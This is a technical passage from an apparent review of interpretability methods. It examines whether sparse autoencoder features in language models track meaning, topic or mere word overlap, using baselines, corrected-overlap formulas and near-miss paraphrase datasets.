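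*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) used a baseline of this kind to compare features rather than texts. An Expander SAE saves storage by letting each feature's direction use only a few of the numbers in the model's activity vector. To test whether it learns different features from an ordinary SAE, Mendoza-Smith paired features from the two SAEs and calculated the Jaccard overlap between the sets of tokens on which each pair fired. An Expander feature counted as "novel" if its highest overlap with any ordinary SAE feature was below 0.1.

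In the smallest version, where each direction used 7 of 512 numbers, 85% of features were novel. This sounds like a very different set of features. But when Mendoza-Smith replaced each feature's tokens with random sets of the same size, 97% counted as novel. A feature that rarely fires will have a low overlap with almost anything, so much of the apparent novelty could come from rarity alone. (The paper's main text says that novelty was above this baseline, but the figures in its appendix show that it was below.)

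A second baseline compared two ordinary SAEs that differed only in their random starting points, and 68% of features were novel. Most of the 85% would therefore have appeared without any change in design.

Another way to deal with common features is to give them less weight. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching*, used SAE features to find equivalent items in different systems, such as the same mathematical statement in two formal languages. They multiplied each feature's activation by

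log(N / (1 + nᵢ))

where N is the number of items and nᵢ is the number that activate feature i. Negative weights become zero, so a feature that fires on every item has no effect.

The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the position of the correct match in a ranked list. A score of 1 means the correct match always came first. Weighting raised the score for matching Russian terms to English ones from 0.252 to 0.765, evidently because common features had been obscuring many correct matches. Without weighting, SAE features did worse than the model's raw activity vectors in 15 of 18 comparisons.

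The same weights could be used in a paraphrase test, where they would lower the floor by discounting features that unrelated sentences share. But they would also discount a feature that tracks a common concept, such as negation, even if it tracks that concept well.

### Would a network that has learned nothing pass?

Pairing sentences at random measures how much a trained model's features overlap when the sentences don't share a meaning. Another kind of baseline uses an untrained language model or an untrained SAE.

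In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the trained weights of Pythia models with random numbers, then trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the resulting activity. The models ranged from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Another language model labelled each feature and used the label to judge which marked tokens had actually activated it. For the larger Pythia models, these judgments were about as accurate for features from the random networks as for features from the trained ones.

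But features from random networks were usually active on only one or a few distinct tokens, while features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range. Untrained networks therefore seem to give features that are easy to describe but mostly track surface form.

Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained language model, mostly Gemma 2 2B, and fixed parts of the SAE at random values. These SAEs scored nearly as well as ordinary ones on standard tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.69 against 0.72 for how well single features identify concepts such as sentiment.

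Those results make random features look a little better than they are. The strongest version was only partly random, since training could turn each feature up to 37° from its starting direction. With the encoder completely fixed, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability.

Neither study ran a paraphrase test. An SAE with random features would probably pass one anyway, provided that the model's own vectors are closer together for paraphrases than for unrelated sentences. If two vectors are at an angle of θ degrees, the probability that they fall on the same side of a random dividing plane through the origin is

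1 − θ/180

If a random feature is active whenever its dot product with a vector is positive, a feature active on one vector has an 83% chance of being active on another vector 30° away, and a 50% chance if the vectors are 90° apart. An SAE's threshold is stricter, but more similar vectors still share more random features.

Yang and colleagues came close to running this test when they replaced their learned features with an equal number of random ones and kept the rarity weights. The score for matching Russian terms to English ones fell from 0.765 to 0.542, so the random features still found many correct matches. Passing a paraphrase test may therefore show only that the language model's activity carries meaning. To attribute the result to the SAE's features, researchers would need to show that learned features separate paraphrases from unrelated sentences more clearly than random ones do.

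Whether an untrained language model would pass probably depends on how many words the sentences share. The system in *Pre-training via Paraphrasing* (2020) had to find related documents before its encoder had learned anything, which was possible because even a random encoder tends to give similar vectors to texts that share many words. *Simple and Effective Paraphrastic Similarity from Parallel Translations* (2019) tested averages of random vectors and found that they fell behind when the two sentences were in different languages, which share few words.

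Both papers used whole vectors instead of SAE features, but the same reasoning should apply. An untrained network would probably separate English paraphrases from unrelated sentences when the paraphrases keep some of the original words. It should do much worse at matching English sentences with Russian paraphrases. This makes Karne's overlap of 0.39 across languages harder to attribute to shared words than the 0.63 within English.

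The result would also depend on the tokens at which the researchers read the features. In an untrained network, most features active at a final full stop would probably be responding to the full stop itself. Paraphrase pairs and unrelated pairs would then both show high overlap, with little difference between them. Taking each feature's maximum over the whole sentence would let shared words contribute directly, so the difference would probably be larger.

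No one seems to have published a paraphrase test of SAE features from an untrained network. Such a test would need a copy of the model with random weights, an SAE trained on that copy's activations, and sentences like the 300 triplets that Karne has released.

### How high could the overlap go?

Overlap can be as high as 1.0, but normally only when a sentence is compared with itself. A more useful ceiling is the highest overlap we could realistically expect between two different texts.

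Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured several such reference points in *Unveiling Language Routing Isolation in Multilingual MoE Models for Interpretable Subnetwork Adaptation*, although not for SAE features. They studied Qwen3-30B-A3B, in which each layer contains 128 small networks called experts and sends each token to only a few of them. For each language, they found the 128 most-used experts out of the 6,144 across all layers, then compared these sets by Jaccard overlap.

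| Comparison | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|
| Two halves of the same data in one language | 0.95 |
| Swahili, two different test sets | 0.77 |
| Spanish and French | 0.741 |
| Bengali, two different test sets | 0.67 |
| Pairs of languages with little training data, average | 0.297 |
| English and Chinese | 0.243 |
| Random sets | 0.011 |

The figure of 0.95 suggests that sampling noise lowers overlap by only about 0.05. Changing the test set lowers it much more, even within one language. Spanish and French have an overlap of 0.741 on the same math problems, about the same as Swahili or Bengali has with itself on different test sets. Compared with 1.0, 0.741 would look like a substantial difference between Spanish and French.

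The bottom of the scale, set by random overlap, is less helpful. Two random sets of 128 experts share an average of 128²/6,144, or about 2.7, which gives the overlap of 0.011. This calculation treats all experts as equally likely, although some may be active in every language. Zheng and colleagues point out that languages with little training data overlap about 27 times as much as random sets. But Karne's unrelated sentences share no meaning and still overlap about 190 times as much as random sets of features, so overlap far above chance is weak evidence.

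We can't split a single sentence into two equivalent halves, so a practical ceiling for Karne's cross-language comparison is 0.63, the overlap between an English sentence and its English paraphrase. The overlap between two independent professional translations of the same sentence into one language could serve as another ceiling.

### Correcting for the floor and the ceiling

With both limits, we can place a measured overlap on a common scale:

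corrected overlap = (observed − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means that the overlap is no higher than the floor, and 1 means that it has reached the ceiling.

This kind of correction is older than SAEs. Language models tend to give all texts somewhat similar vectors, because some directions are strong for every input. In 2019, Kawin Ethayarajh subtracted the average similarity between randomly chosen words before interpreting the similarity of particular words. BERTScore, which compares a generated text with a reference text, later used the rescaling (score − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. This is the same formula with a ceiling of 1.

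Random pairs can also be too easy a comparison. *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020) trained a classifier to distinguish paraphrases from randomly paired phrases. The classifier might have been able to do this from word overlap alone, so the study added a version in which every pair, paraphrase or not, had exactly 50% word overlap.

For Karne's English sentences and Russian paraphrases, the observed overlap is 0.39 and the floor is 0.13. With a ceiling of 1.0, the corrected overlap is

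(0.39 − 0.13) / (1.0 − 0.13) = 0.26/0.87 ≈ 0.30

With a ceiling of 0.63, it is

(0.39 − 0.13) / (0.63 − 0.13) = 0.26/0.50 = 0.52

The first result compares the Russian paraphrase with an exact copy of the English sentence. The second compares it with an English paraphrase, which is fairer because the Russian text also changes the wording. Above the floor, the Russian paraphrase shows about half as much overlap as the English one. Even 0.63 may be too high a ceiling, since English paraphrases also share a language, a script and some words with the original. A lower ceiling would raise the corrected figure.

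The result also depends on how we measure overlap. If we use the share of each sentence's features that the other sentence also activates, the three overlaps of 0.13, 0.39 and 0.63 become 23%, 56% and 77%. Applying the same correction to these percentages gives higher results.

| Ceiling | Corrected Jaccard overlap | Corrected share of features |
|---|---|---|
| Identical sentence | 0.30 | 0.43 |
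| English paraphrase | 0.52 | 0.61 |

Correction can also change how models compare. In the March study, the English difference stayed near 0.28 at every model size, but after correction with a ceiling of 1.0, the larger Gemma models no longer match the smallest. Corrected overlap falls from 0.43 in the smallest model to 0.35 in the largest, because the largest has a lower floor and the same difference covers less of the available range. In Serbian Latin, larger models still do better after correction, with corrected overlap rising from 0.20 to 0.36. The English decline might disappear if each model's ceiling were measured, because paraphrases may have a lower realistic maximum overlap when features are finer-grained.

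Averages over layers can also hide variation between layers. The overlap between English sentences and their Russian paraphrases reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers of Gemma-3-27B, while the overlap between English paraphrases stayed roughly flat across layers, at about 0.63. If the floor in those lower-middle layers is close to its average of 0.13, the corrected overlap is (0.57 − 0.13)/(0.63 − 0.13), or 0.88. In that part of the model, paraphrasing a sentence in Russian would preserve nearly as many of its features as paraphrasing it in English.

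## How much of the overlap comes from shared words?

Subtracting the baseline overlap measured on random sentence pairs doesn't remove the effect of words that a paraphrase shares with the original sentence but a random sentence doesn't. An SAE whose features detected only individual words could therefore pass a paraphrase test.

The earlier sentence about suspected cases of H5N1 in Croatia and Denmark shares five of its ten words with its paraphrase. If an SAE had one feature per word, each active whenever its word appears, the two sentences' active sets would overlap by 5/15, or 0.33. An unrelated sentence of ten words might share only "in" and "and", for an overlap of 2/18, or 0.11. The difference of 0.22 is close to the average difference of 0.26 in Karne's March study, although no feature in this hypothetical SAE tracks meaning.

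Paraphrase instructions tend to preserve the words whose effect is hardest to control for. In Karne's June study, the instruction to keep names, numbers and technical terms protects the meaning, but many of these words are rare. A feature for "Croatia" is active on so few sentences that it adds almost nothing to the floor, but it can be active on both sentences in a paraphrase pair about Croatia, so subtracting the floor doesn't remove its effect. Karne reports sentence lengths in words and tokens, but not how many words each paraphrase shares with its original.

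### Phrases with equal word overlap

Researchers ran into this problem before SAEs were in use. In *Assessing Phrasal Representation and Composition in Transformers* (2020), Lang Yu and Allyson Ettinger tested whether a language model's vector for a two-word phrase represents the meaning of the phrase or just the two words. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT, XLNet and XLM-RoBERTa.

Yu and Ettinger tested models on 3,345 pairs of phrases that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 1. "Average person" and "ordinary citizen", for example, scored 0.724. The similarity between the models' vectors correlated strongly with these ratings. Yu and Ettinger then kept only the 410 pairs in which both phrases contain the same two words in opposite orders. People rated "adult female" and "female adult" at 0.812, but "law school" and "school law" at only 0.382. Word overlap is complete in both pairs,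 so a model has to combine the words to tell the pairs apart. On this subset, the correlation with human ratings fell to roughly zero in many cases. Putting the phrases inside full sentences helped, but the best correlation was still below 0.3.

The other test trained a classifier to recognize paraphrases from the two phrases' vectors. The classifier was very accurate on 13,050 pairs with varying word overlap. Yu and Ettinger then built a set of 11,770 pairs in which exactly half the words were the same, whether or not the phrases were paraphrases. For example, "communication infrastructure" was paired with the paraphrase "telecommunications infrastructure" and the non-paraphrase "data infrastructure". On this set, accuracy fell to slightly above chance (50%), and it reached only about 60% with sentence context.

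These models are old and small, and more recent ones clearly do better. Deng's experiment also kept word overlap equal. A classifier did well when both sentences were in one prompt, but most models that encoded each sentence separately did little better than guessing. The paraphrase test for SAE features also processes each sentence separately, so the older warning may still apply to it.

### Same word or same meaning?

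Yu and Ettinger held shared words constant. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) instead varied shared words and shared meaning independently and measured how much each contributes. They were interested in neurons (the individual units inside a model) that respond to several apparently unrelated things. A neuron that is active for both a river bank and a savings bank might simply be responding to the word "bank", though researchers usually explain such neurons by superposition.

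Their design has four kinds of sentence pair. In this illustration, the first sentence is always "The bank approved the loan."

| | Same sense | Different sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "She works at a bank." | "They fished from the bank." |
| **Different word** | "The lender raised its rates." | "The violin needs new strings." |

The sentences came from SemCor, a collection of English text in which people have marked the sense of each word. Ait Hou and Hwa selected 407 nouns and verbs, each with two clearly different senses and at least five sentences per sense. They recorded the activations of the model's neurons at the last token of the target word and compared the resulting vectors by cosine similarity.

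In all nine models, from BERT (110 million parameters) to LLaMA-2-70B (70 billion), pairs that shared only a word were more similar than pairs that shared only a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the average similarity was 0.117 for the same word in different senses and 0.076 for different words with the same sense. Jaccard overlap gave the same order in GPT-2, but it is a rather blunt measure here because of how Ait Hou and Hwa defined an active neuron. They counted a neuron as active if its absolute activation was above the median for that sentence, so every sentence activates half of the neurons, and even two random sets would score 1/3.

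To compare models, they defined a *lexical contribution ratio*:

R = (S_word − S_sense) / (S_both − S_neither)

S_word is the average similarity of pairs that share only the word, S_sense of pairs that share only the sense, S_both of pairs that share both, and S_neither of pairs that share neither. A positive R means sharing a word adds more similarity than sharing a sense, and an R of 1 means the word accounts for all of the added similarity.

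The ratio is easier to interpret as a percentage. Suppose sharing a word raises similarity by w, sharing a sense raises it by s, and sharing both raises it by w + s. Then R = (w − s)/(w + s), and the word's share of the total increase is

w / (w + s) = (1 + R) / 2

LLaMA-2-70B has an R of 0.45, so the word accounts for about 73% of the increase and the sense for about 27%. This assumes that the two effects add up. Ait Hou and Hwa found that they nearly do, with a discrepancy below 0.04 in every model. This discrepancy is small compared with the average gap of 0.119 between S_word and S_sense in GPT-2, but it could matter more in LLaMA-2-70B, where the gap is only 0.041.

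### How the balance changes with depth

In GPT-2, R falls from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share falls from about 87% to 65%. R also declines in other models, though not always steadily. In ELECTRA, it reaches its lowest value halfway through and then rises to 0.54.

| Model | Before the first layer | First layer | Lowest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
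| BERT | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.21 |
| ELECTRA | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The first column of numbers uses the model's token vectors before any layer has processed them. These vectors depend only on the token, so a high ratio is unsurprising. Ait Hou and Hwa note that R is even higher in the first layer of every left-to-right model for which they made this comparison, and conclude that the models amplify word form. But the increase is only 0.02 to 0.03 in five of the six models, and GPT-2's R is below its starting value by the second layer. A simpler description is that a model starts with the word and gradually adds its meaning.

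The design also favors form in two ways. First, the words match exactly or nearly so, while the meanings match only approximately. A lender isn't quite a bank, and the rest of the sentence differs too. Second, the neurons are read at the target word. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA process text from left to right, so at "bank" in "The bank was steep", the only preceding context is "The", which doesn't show which sense is meant. BERT and ELECTRA can also use the words that follow, and Ait Hou and Hwa found that R falls faster with depth in these two models.

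### Do SAE features separate word senses?

Researchers train SAEs partly to separate the different things that a single neuron responds to, so Ait Hou and Hwa also tested SAEs for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M on the same ambiguous words. For each word, they took the features that were active in more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense. They called a feature *sense-blind* if it fired for both senses and its average activation differed between them by less than half a standard deviation.

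Depending on the layer and the SAE, 18% to 36% of the active features were sense-blind. A larger SAE did not lower this share. In the middle of GPT-2, the share was 24% with about 32,000 features and 26% with about 128,000.

The true figure may be higher, because the test used only about ten sentences per sense. With samples that small, a feature that responds equally on average to both senses would still show a difference of more than half a standard deviation about a quarter of the time.

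But a sense-blind feature doesn't necessarily detect a word. Ait Hou and Hwa single out a GPT-2 feature that was sense-blind for 232 different words, including "foot", "church" and "win". Its automatic label describes it as responding to intensifying adjectives and adverbs, yet it fired on 47.5% of all inputs. They conclude that it encodes lexical form, but a feature that responds to 232 unrelated words can't be identifying any one of them. It looks more like the dense features that Sun and colleagues studied, some of which track a token's position or part of speech.

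The SAE test also had no synonym pairs, so it can't show whether a feature active for "bank" is also active for "lender". The finding that form outweighs meaning applies to neurons. For SAE features, the test shows only that a substantial minority don't distinguish between a word's senses.

### Switching off neurons and directions

If some neurons represent a word's sense and others only its form, removing one group should affect the model differently from removing the other. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this in GPT-2. They chose the neurons in each group by comparing two senses of each of 53 words. They then replaced each neuron's activation with its average value and measured the change in *perplexity*, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well.

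| Neurons replaced | Change on sense A sentences | Change on sense B sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for sense B made sense B sentences harder to predict and barely affected the others. The result for sense A is less convincing because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity of sense A sentences slightly more than replacing the sense A neurons did (0.64 against 0.55), though in the opposite direction. Ait Hou and Hwa acknowledge that the effects are small and treat the order of the four kinds of pair as their main evidence. In the 12- and 13-billion-parameter models, replacing sense-selective neurons changed the output only 1.2 to 2.1 times as much as replacing other neurons, compared with 3 to 5 times in the smaller models.

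They also tried removing word form directly. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activity for the word's synonyms from the average activity for the word itself, which should leave mainly the word's form. They then found the directions along which these differences varied most. Removing 20 directions, less than 1% of the total, reduced R from 0.65 to 0.41 in GPT-2 and from 0.59 to 0.29 in Pythia-1B. With 50 directions removed, pairs that shared only a meaning became more similar than pairs that shared only a word. (The paper describes synonym similarity as falling and same-word similarity as rising, but this would have widened the gap, so the signs are probably reversed.)

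Some of this improvement is inevitable, because the method removes the directions that separate words from their synonyms. Still, surprisingly few directions had to be removed. If the same is true of recent models, researchers could remove these directions before running a paraphrase test and measure how much of the overlap remains.

Ait Hou and Hwa accept that sense-blind neurons may be useful to the model, perhaps by representing a word before the model determines its sense. Because SemCor's text dates from the 1960s, they repeated the main comparison on Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns in three models and got the same result. But the newest of their nine models, LLaMA-2, is from 2023, so the balance between form and meaning in current models remains unknown.

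### Supposed reasoning features

Inserting a word into unrelated text tests more directly whether a feature responds to that word. Ma and colleagues used this test on the 100 candidate reasoning features in each of their settings.

For each feature, they found the tokens on which it was most active on average. They took 64-token passages of web text and put three of these tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or replaced random words with them. Other versions inserted sequences of two or three tokens, or added the words that usually come before the token. The researchers measured, in standard deviations, how much each insertion raised the feature's highest activation in the passage. They classified the feature's strongest response as large (at least 0.8), medium (0.5 to 0.8), small (0.2 to 0.5) or negligible.

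This table gives the results for candidates chosen using worked solutions to math problems, with one layer from each model.

| Model | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 63% | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 46% | 12% | 19% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 18% | 28% | 17% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23% | 6% | 16% | 55% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 18% | 36% | 44% |

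In the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models, the inserted tokens raised activation by an average of 0.52 to 1.47 standard deviations, depending on the setting, compared with an original difference of 0.68 to 1.04 between reasoning text and web text. A few tokens could have about as much effect as actual reasoning. In the one setting where Ma and colleagues compared methods in detail, putting the tokens at the start worked best for about 70% of the features, so most features did not need the tokens to appear in a natural context.

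The familiar range of 45% to 90% for token-sensitive features combines large, medium and small responses, and it covers only the Gemma 3 and DeepSeek models. The range for large responses alone is 23% to 66%. In the two Gemma 2 models, it is 1% to 8%. Sensitivity to particular tokens evidently depends heavily on the model, its SAE or both.

A response to inserted tokens also doesn't prove that a feature detects only those tokens. A feature that responded to reasoning in any wording, as well as to the word "therefore", would be classified as token-sensitive. The researchers recorded the highest activation anywhere in the passage, so a single token was enough to produce a response.

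For some of the remaining features, Ma and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro examples of text that activated the feature and asked it to guess what the feature detected. Gemini then wrote text that contained no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased the reasoning text to keep the logic but avoid the suspected pattern. The text without reasoning had to reach half of the feature's highest activation on the original examples, and the paraphrase had to stay below 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds to try. None of the 248 features examined in the main experiments qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to openers such as "Let's break down" or to formal phrases such as "We are given".

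This is strong evidence against treating any of these features as a reliable detector of reasoning. It is weaker evidence about how they behave on ordinary paraphrases, because Gemini was searching for failures and only had to find a few. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many features, which tests of single features would miss.

### Why meaning seems to win in sentence studies

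Word form has a larger effect than meaning in Ait Hou and Hwa's experiment, while Karne's sentences seem to share features mainly because of their meaning. The two results are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Karne compared paraphrases, which share meaning and some words, with unrelated sentences, which share neither. No pair had the same words and a different meaning, so Karne did not test form against meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa also found that synonyms are more similar than unrelated words, which is the closest equivalent to Karne's result.

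A sentence and its paraphrase also share more meaning than two sentences linked only by a pair of related words. If one sentence uses "bank" and another uses "lender", they have one concept in common but may otherwise be about different things, whereas a paraphrase keeps the whole meaning, including who was involved and what happened to them. We should therefore expect meaning to contribute more to the overlap between paraphrases.

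Another difference is where the researchers read the model's activity. At the word "bank", features for that word are likely to be active. Karne read the features at the final token, usually a full stop, after the model had processed the whole sentence. A feature that fires only on the token "Denmark" would be inactive there. The model can still carry information about earlier words forward, so reading at the final token reduces the effect of shared words but doesn't eliminate it.

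How much of the overlap comes from shared words probably also depends on the layer. According to *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026), 91% of the features in GPT-2 Small that respond to a single token are in its first layer. Ma and colleagues measured how much of each feature's activation came from its 30 strongest tokens in Gemma-3-4B, and found that features in the middle layers depended least on particular tokens. An average over all layers, like Karne's, therefore combines layers where form probably dominates with layers where it matters less.

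A model can represent two uses of a word very similarly and still encode the difference between them. Ait Hou and Hwa trained a classifier on GPT-2's neurons, and it identified the correct sense of 20 ambiguous nouns 88% of the time, even though word form influenced the overall similarity more than meaning did.

The best evidence that shared words don't explain Karne's results comes from pairs with few or no words in common. In Karne's March study, originals and paraphrases in different Serbian scripts shared no tokens except punctuation, yet their overlap was 0.19 above the floor, compared with 0.23 when both were in the same script. The June comparison of English and Russian is stricter because the words also differ. Karne told Claude to write names in their usual Russian form, so "Kennedy" became "Кеннеди". The overlap was 0.26 above the floor. Shared spelling can explain very little of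 this, although a feature for Kennedy that works in both alphabets could contribute.

### Controlling for shared words

For sentences in one language, the most direct control is an unrelated sentence that shares as many words with the original as the paraphrase does. "Croatia and Denmark will meet in the semifinal on Sunday" shares four of its ten words with the sentence about H5N1, and the paraphrase shares five. If the paraphrase still has a much higher feature overlap, the names and function words can't be the main reason. Good unrelated sentences are hard to find, and the more words they share with the original, the more likely they are to share its topic too. The extreme case is a near-miss pair, in which two sentences use almost the same words but make different claims.

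How we count shared words also matters. In Yu and Ettinger's example, "communication infrastructure" shares one word with each of "telecommunications infrastructure" and "data infrastructure", but "telecommunications" also contains "communication". A language model's tokenizer may split the longer word into pieces that include the shorter one. Researchers should therefore match word stems and tokens as well as whole words.

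Another option is to use only paraphrases that share no content words with the original, like the earlier example of the ferry in the fog and the boat in the mist. But many sentences can't be paraphrased this way. "H5N1" could become "bird flu", which is less precise, but "Denmark" has no good substitute. The remaining sentences would tend to be simple ones without names or numbers, so the result might not apply to news or technical writing.

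Two sentences with no words in common can still match in the meanings of their individual words. In *Investigating Idiomaticity in Word Representations*, He, Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested how models handle this with idioms in English and Portuguese. An "eager beaver" is a hardworking person, but replacing each word with a synonym gives "impatient rodent". Neither phrase shares a word with the idiom, and only "hardworking person" shares its meaning. They concluded that the models, which are now old, still depended on superficial clues from the individual words. A paraphrase test could include similar pairs to separate the meaning of a sentence from the meanings of its words.

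With enough sentences, we can also keep every pair and adjust for shared words statistically. A regression might predict the feature overlap J of each pair from its word overlap W and a variable P, which is 1 for paraphrases and 0 for unrelated pairs:

J = a + b·P + c·W + error

The coefficient b estimates how much more feature overlap paraphrases have than unrelated sentences with the same number of shared words. In an invented example, average feature overlap is 0.54 for paraphrases and 0.28 for unrelated pairs, and average word overlap is 0.35 for paraphrases and 0.10 for unrelated pairs. If c is 0.4, shared words account for 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10 of the 0.26 difference in feature overlap, and b is the remaining 0.16.

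This is easy to do, and Karne's 300 released triplets would be enough for a first attempt. But the regression needs some paraphrases with low word overlap and some unrelated pairs with high word overlap. Otherwise, its estimate of b relies on extrapolating to kinds of pairs that aren't in the data. The regression can also attribute too much of the feature overlap to shared words, because paraphrases that keep more words may also stay closer to the original meaning.

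To test whether individual features respond to shared words, researchers could identify the features that a sentence and its paraphrase share, then insert the words the two have in common into an unrelated sentence, much as Ma and colleagues did with reasoning tokens. Any shared feature that activates is responding at least partly to those words. Wang and colleagues offer a way to screen features in advance. They used a language model to look for a rule based only on form, such as a fixed phrase, a name or a punctuation mark, that would explain at least eight of a feature's ten example passages. Recalculating the overlap without the features that fit such a rule would show how much of it depended on them.

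## Does overlap show the same claim or only the same topic?

Even if an experiment controls perfectly for shared words, a paraphrase has the same topic as the original, while a randomly chosen sentence usually doesn't. A feature that responds to any sentence about public spending will be active for both a sentence about a budget and its paraphrase, whatever they claim. It therefore contributes to the paraphrase overlapping with the original more than an unrelated sentence does, even though it doesn't track the claim.

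Karne did not match the unrelated partners to the 300 original sentences by topic or genre. The largest topics among the originals are travel and tourism (30.3%), science and technology (26.3%), and history and geography (16.7%). Squaring each topic's share and adding the results gives about 0.22, so if the partners cover the same mix of topics, at least 78% of them share no broad topic with their original. About two-thirds also come from a different source, so a sentence from a news report might be paired with one from a travel guide.

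A shared topic could explain even Karne's result for English sentences and Russian paraphrases, which can't be due to shared words. A feature that activates on budgets in both languages would be enough to raise the overlap.

### Do SAE features track topics?

Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, argue that topics are what SAE features generally represent. A topic model describes each document as a mixture of themes that recur across a collection. Girrbach and Akata assume that a document's vector D is the sum of many small contributions, each in the direction of one topic, plus some noise. With a few further assumptions, the most probable topic strengths a₁, a₂, … are the ones that minimize

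|D − (a₁·d₁ + a₂·d₂ + …)|² / 2σ² + β·(a₁ + a₂ + …)

Here d₁, d₂, … are the topic directions, σ² is the amount of noise, and β is a constant. This is also the training objective of early SAEs.

The derivation shows that an SAE is a sensible tool for finding topics if the directions in the vectors stand for topics. It can't show that they do, because the formula would be the same if they stood for words or claims. The practical results are better evidence. When Girrbach and Akata merged SAE features into topics, these were more coherent than the topics from strong existing methods. But their SAEs used vectors for whole documents and images, where topic probably matters more than it does at a single token.

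Token-level features carry plenty of topic information too. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (2026) trained detectors to recognize a text's topic at each token from the SAE features of Gemma 3 1B. Using only 1,500 of the 163,840 features, the detectors reached an average F1 score of 94% to 96%. F1 combines missed detections and false alarms into one figure. A trained detector can combine weak evidence from many features, so we can't infer from these scores how many individual features track topic.

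Removing topic features from a paraphrase test would show how much the result depends on them. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025), which builds topics from counts of SAE features, uses a language model to filter out features irrelevant to topic, such as low-level grammatical ones. A paraphrase test could use the opposite filter and recalculate the overlap from the remaining features.

### Approving and rejecting a budget

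The examples Karne gave validators show why topic and claim need separate tests. The original sentence is "The committee voted to approve the budget on Tuesday." An acceptable paraphrase is "On Tuesday, the committee approved the budget by vote." The version in which the committee votes to *reject* the budget is a *near miss* because it uses almost the same words but makes a different claim.

The original and the paraphrase each contain eight distinct words and share five, so their word overlap is 5/11, or 0.45. The original and the near miss share seven of their eight words, for an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78. A measure based only on shared words will therefore rank the near miss, which makes the opposite claim, above the paraphrase.

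Three hypothetical features would respond to these sentences differently.

| Feature | Original | Paraphrase | Near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic: public budgets | on | on | on |
| Word: "voted" | on | off | on |
| Claim: someone approves a budget | on | on | off |

All three features would be off for an unrelated sentence, such as one about Roman coins. A test with only a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence can't distinguish the topic feature from the claim feature, because both are on for the paraphrase and off for the unrelated sentence. Only the near miss, which shares the topic but makes a different claim, can separate them.

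A feature's label may not show whether the feature tracks meaning or surface form. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes features from their directions instead of their top examples, discusses a feature labelled "lasting, enduring, eternal states" on Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE features. In the texts that activate the feature most, its activation consistently peaks on the word "forever".

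It might seem that the overlap with a near miss should simply replace the floor. But a near miss also keeps most of the original's meaning: the same committee, budget and day. Suppose the original activates ten features, of which six respond to the topic and participants, three to particular words that the paraphrase changes, and one to the claim. If the paraphrase and the near miss each activate ten features as well, the overlaps are

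paraphrase: (6 + 1)/13 ≈ 0.54

near miss: (6 + 3)/11 ≈ 0.82

The near miss has a much higher overlap than the paraphrase, even though the SAE has a feature that tracks the claim perfectly. If we replaced that feature with a seventh topic feature, the paraphrase's overlap would still be 0.54, which is higher than an unrelated sentence's. Neither comparison shows whether the claim feature exists.

### Near-miss pairs before SAEs

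Researchers first built near-miss pairs in large numbers to test models that detect paraphrases. In the main training set for that task, a collection of Quora questions, about 80% of the pairs with identical words were paraphrases. A model could therefore do well by assuming that two questions with the same words have the same meaning.

Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS*, a set of 108,463 sentence pairs for which this shortcut often fails. They labelled the words of a sentence by type, such as place name or adjective, then swapped words of the same type and kept the result if it scored as plausible under a language model. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" becomes "Flights from Florida to New York". Swapping mostly produced non-paraphrases, so they added paraphrases by translating sentences into German and back. Five people judged each pair.

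BERT, trained on the Quora questions, was right on 90.5% of ordinary Quora pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of these PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so calling every pair a paraphrase would have been almost as accurate. After BERT also trained on about 12,000 PAWS pairs, its accuracy on PAWS rose to 85.0%, with no loss on ordinary pairs. A model that ignored word order improved only from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT could evidently learn to use word order, but its original training did little to encourage this.

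Measures of text similarity had the same weakness. *BERTScore* (2019) found that most of them fell almost to chance on PAWS. *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors* (2021) compared a sentence with a paraphrase that shared few of its words and a non-paraphrase that shared many. The non-paraphrase scored clearly higher. This design is close to Karne's triplets, but it uses a non-paraphrase with similar wording instead of an unrelated sentence.

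*Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* (Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar, 2022) divides such test sets into pairs where high word overlap points to the right answer and pairs where it points to the wrong one. One set, HANS, tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. "The lawyer visited the doctors" doesn't follow from "The doctors visited the lawyer," though both use the same words. On the pairs where overlap misleads, a small version of RoBERTa scored 9.7% after one pass through its training data, and a larger version scored 92.4% after six. On PAWS, the best model, which had not trained on PAWS pairs, reached only 56.6%.

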